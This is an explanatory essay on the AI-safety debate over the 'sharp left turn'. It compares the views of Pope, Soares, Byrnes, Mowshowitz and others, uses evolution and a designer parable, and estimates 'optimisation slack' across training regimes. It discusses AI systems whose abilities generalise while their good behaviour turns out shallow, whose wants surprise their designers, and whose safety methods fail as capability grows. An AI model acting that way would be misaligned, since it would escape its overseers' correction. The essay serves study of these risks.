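Suppose we start out thinking that the general tendency has an even chance of existing, and that it would certainly have caused a surge. The effect of learning that the surge happened then depends on how likely it would have been otherwise:

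| Chance of the human surge without a general tendency | Chance that the tendency exists, after seeing the surge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% (Pope's view) | 50%, unchanged |

Mowshowitz tested Pope's position with an imaginary history in which civilisation arrived through millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to maximise their number of descendants. He argued that we would surely worry less about sudden jumps in AI if this had happened, so the real history must count as evidence too. Pope replied that such a history would be close to impossible and would overturn nearly everything he believes about how learning systems improve.

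The bottom row of the table looks too strong. Chimpanzees and the early toolmakers had large ratios without a surge, so Pope's mechanism can't have made a surge certain. The human case therefore still carries some weight as evidence, though nobody can say how much without knowing what started the surge. Kulveit's reply makes this point in its title.

### How long a learner runs uncorrected

Byrnes thinks the usual comparison with evolution is a poor guide, and replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev, who stands for the programmers of an advanced AI. Ev built human brains 100,000 years ago, gave them drives that led to many descendants in the Africa of the time, and left. If she returned today, she would find people eating ice cream, using contraception and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Their drives still work as she designed them, but people have changed their surroundings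 beyond anything she tested.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes her absence as optimisation slack, the room that an inner learner has before the outer process corrects it. The essay suggests that slack might be measured by counting the unsupervised steps between rewarded actions. Applied to the cases above, the count gives:

| Process | Steps between corrections |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 token |
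| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | more than 10,000 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks that take a person an hour or two | about 1 million tokens |
| Ordinary use, if nobody trains on the records | no correction |
| Natural selection | about 1.2 billion brain updates |

A token and a brain update are different things, so only very large differences in the table mean much, but training has moved a long way from the top row towards the bottom one since Pope wrote. The dispute is also about more than slack. One comment under the essay argues that Pope's side would concede if there were a lot of slack, while Soares's side would not be reassured if there were only a little, because they doubt that people could or would use the control they had.

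### What each side expects

Pope predicts that AI systems will gain abilities in a new field only when their training data expand to cover it. He also expects safety methods to survive most improvements in capability. He compared eight such methods with eleven recent advances, including better optimisers and longer training on good text, and expected no pair to conflict badly. His main exception was interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because those workings change with the network's design. He based these views on judgement rather than experiments, though he urged people to run them.

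Soares predicts the reverse on both counts. He expects the system's abilities to spread to fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for the most skilled feats, and its good behaviour to turn out to be shallow.

Byrnes expects a new kind of system whose knowledge keeps growing in any field, including fields without a checker. He thinks its designers will be surprised by what it wants once it has options they never imagined. Greenblatt's reply to Patel suggests a smoother path, in which learning from experience improves gradually and companies keep finding cheaper ways around its weaknesses.

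Mowshowitz, who makes the most specific prediction about speed, expects a few years in which AI systems accelerate research, then some months in which people are mostly uninvolved. Pope would call this a sharp left turn only if safety methods stopped working at the same time.
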